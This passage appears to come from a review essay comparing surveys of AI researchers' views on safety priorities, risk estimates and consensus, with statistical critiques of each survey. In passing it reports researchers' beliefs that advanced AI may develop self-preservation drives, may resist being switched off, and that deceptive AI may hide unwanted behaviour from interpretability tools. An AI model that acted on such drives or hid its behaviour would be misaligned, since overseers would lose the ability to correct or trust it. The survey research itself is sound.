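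On another question, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, but their views varied with when they expected artificial general intelligence to arrive. The organisers defined this as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who gave it an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards spending more, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. Agreement on spending could therefore rise or fall as forecasts change, without anyone solving a problem or changing their mind about methods.

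People who expected advanced AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Forecasts of when it will arrive therefore account for only around 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25 squared).

Several readers objected to the sample. One said that the organisers chose attendees partly for their similar views, gave them widely read memos arguing for more attention to power grabs, and then reported their agreement. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that existing disagreement over resources was part of the reason for the survey. The critic added that some people might have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one cause means less for another, while others wanted everything to grow. As the earlier comment about five clusters suggests, a different guest list might have produced a different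 consensus.

### What other AI researchers know about safety

Most AI researchers do not specialise in safety, but they write many of the papers on it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and fewer than one in ten were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

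Respondents said how well they knew several terms from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

| Concept | Knew it fairly well or better | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
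|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

The paper's abstract describes the 21% for instrumental convergence as the share who "had heard of" it, which understates how many people knew the term. Even so, fewer than a quarter had a fair knowledge of scalable oversight, a problem listed since 2016.

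Specialists in any mature science use terms that researchers in neighbouring fields don't know, so outsiders' ignorance of safety terms does not count against a paradigm. In the same survey, 41% of respondents knew at most the name of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning. Ignorance of safety terms is more relevant to the growth of safety research, because most authors of recent safety papers have no visible link to specialist organisations, and some may use the field's headings without having learned the ideas behind them.

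Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that AI systems would have no goals of their own, and that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that one can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

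Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms. The correlations are also weak, at most 0.30 in absolute value for the main beliefs. Field gave respondents a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. One short passage conveys much less than the research literature, but the result gives little support to the idea that better information would bring the two groups together.

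The groups were closer on some questions than the two clusters suggest. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 out of 5 and academics 3.35 on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. They differed more on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, with safety researchers averaging 1.29 and academics 2.93. Many academics apparently accepted that advanced AI might try to preserve itself but were less sure that it would succeed. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from just seven people.

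### What worries 4,260 AI researchers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed a far larger group for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. The responses date from June and July 2024.

Their most useful question for comparing priorities was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 3.8% named the difficulty of understanding how AI systems work. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

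O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a correction to the emphasis on existential risk in public debate and AI safety. The result is good evidence that most AI researchers did not put that risk first in 2024, but it does not show how many took it seriously, because each person could name only one main worry. Someone might put a 10% probability on a catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening already. According to Field, about 40% of respondents in a large survey by AI Impacts, a research group, gave catastrophic outcomes a probability above 10%. In Field's own survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These results are compatible with the 3%, since the questions were so different.

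Category sizes also depend on how finely one divides the answers, as they do when one compares lists, and dividing them into 51 codes makes each concern look small. Malicious use and misuse together account for up to 20.5%. Existential risk, alignment and control, and the difficulty of understanding AI together account for up to 10.8%. The true totals may be lower, because O'Donovan and colleagues could give one answer up to three codes. No grouping would make existential risk the main concern.

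*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey team's article from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, presents the results as evidence of how people close to the technology see its risks, not as predictions. On that reading, the survey describes the wider community that safety research draws on. In mid-2024, that community had no single dominant worry, and most of its members had no reason to start from the safety field's list of problems.

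### Polls on disputed questions

A 2026 poll deliberately looked for disagreement. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers. It then put those statements and one more to readers of a forum, who cast 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement. When Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) opened the forum vote in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, they explained that people they had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. One would expect this from AE Studio's finding that researchers often misjudge one another's beliefs.

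Respondents answered on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Answers spread evenly over the scale's 11 points would have a standard deviation of about 3.2. The panel's answers had that standard deviation on whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on existential risk. The panel leaned towards agreeing (+1.2), while the forum's readers leaned towards disagreeing (−1.2).

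The panel's answer reflects who was on it. A commenter counted about five of the 14 members as mainly animal welfare or digital minds researchers, and two more as focused on suffering or on AI's effects on animals. The commenter doubted that anyone would say nearly half of core alignment researchers worked on such subjects. CaML accepted the criticism.

A more technical statement was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. Of the forum's voters, 84% agreed, while the panel was almost evenly divided, with an average of +0.4. One panel member thought hiding would become a problem only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave a model a lot of control over training. Another expected an arms race. Some of the disagreement may be about which conditions people had in mind, and an experiment that varied the training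 pressure could settle part of it.

The forum was most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects the suffering of animals and other non-humans, with a standard deviation of 3.1. CaML noticed that people used "neglected" in two senses. Those who agreed tended to compare the attention the subject gets with the amount of suffering at stake, while those who disagreed compared it with the attention most people give the subject. Both groups could have accepted the same facts, so a more careful question might have produced much less division. A vague question can also hide disagreement.

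### Whether agreement is growing

Some surveys of AI forecasts repeat their questions. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with 2,778 respondents, as one of a series. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which covers expert views on AI's capabilities, adoption and impact. But no survey seems to have asked the same population of safety researchers the same questions about research problems more than once. The existing surveys describe agreement only at particular times, so they cannot show whether it is increasing.

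Two surveys found majority support for slowing AI development, but they differed in wording and sample, so they are weak evidence of a trend. More than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. It would be a considerable change if AI researchers in general now held a view that was once typical of safety specialists, but people who are worried may be more likely to answer such surveys.

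Signatures are even harder to interpret, because only people who agree with a petition sign it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, who helped write the 2016 and 2021 lists, signed it and wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The petition suggests that concern inside the companies has grown since O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in 2024, but its supporters could disagree completely about which technical problems matter.

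Even a repeated survey could mislead if the field's membership changed. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers consider evaluations the top priority, and over two years 100 newcomers join, 80 of whom agree. The share rises from 40% to 60% although nobody has changed their mind. A paradigm can spread this way, as Franklin's theory did, but so can a fashion, especially if funders recruit people to work on evaluations. Following the same individuals over time would let researchers distinguish changes of mind from the effect of newcomers.

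They would also need larger samples. For circuit analysis, the standard error of the average importance rating is √(2.95 ÷ 7), or about 0.65. If a second survey of seven other people had the same spread, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.92. The average would have to move by roughly 1.8 points, on a scale that spans four points, to show with fair confidence that opinion had changed.

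Some groundwork for a better study already exists. O'Brien and colleagues have considered a continuously updated version of their survey, and CaML followed its first polls a month later with *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, which included several of the same panel members. A useful series would keep some questions and respondents the same, ask people to name problems before showing them a list, and ask what result would persuade them that each problem was solved. If researchers from different camps gave increasingly similar answers to that last question, that would be evidence of shared standards, which ratings of importance cannot provide.
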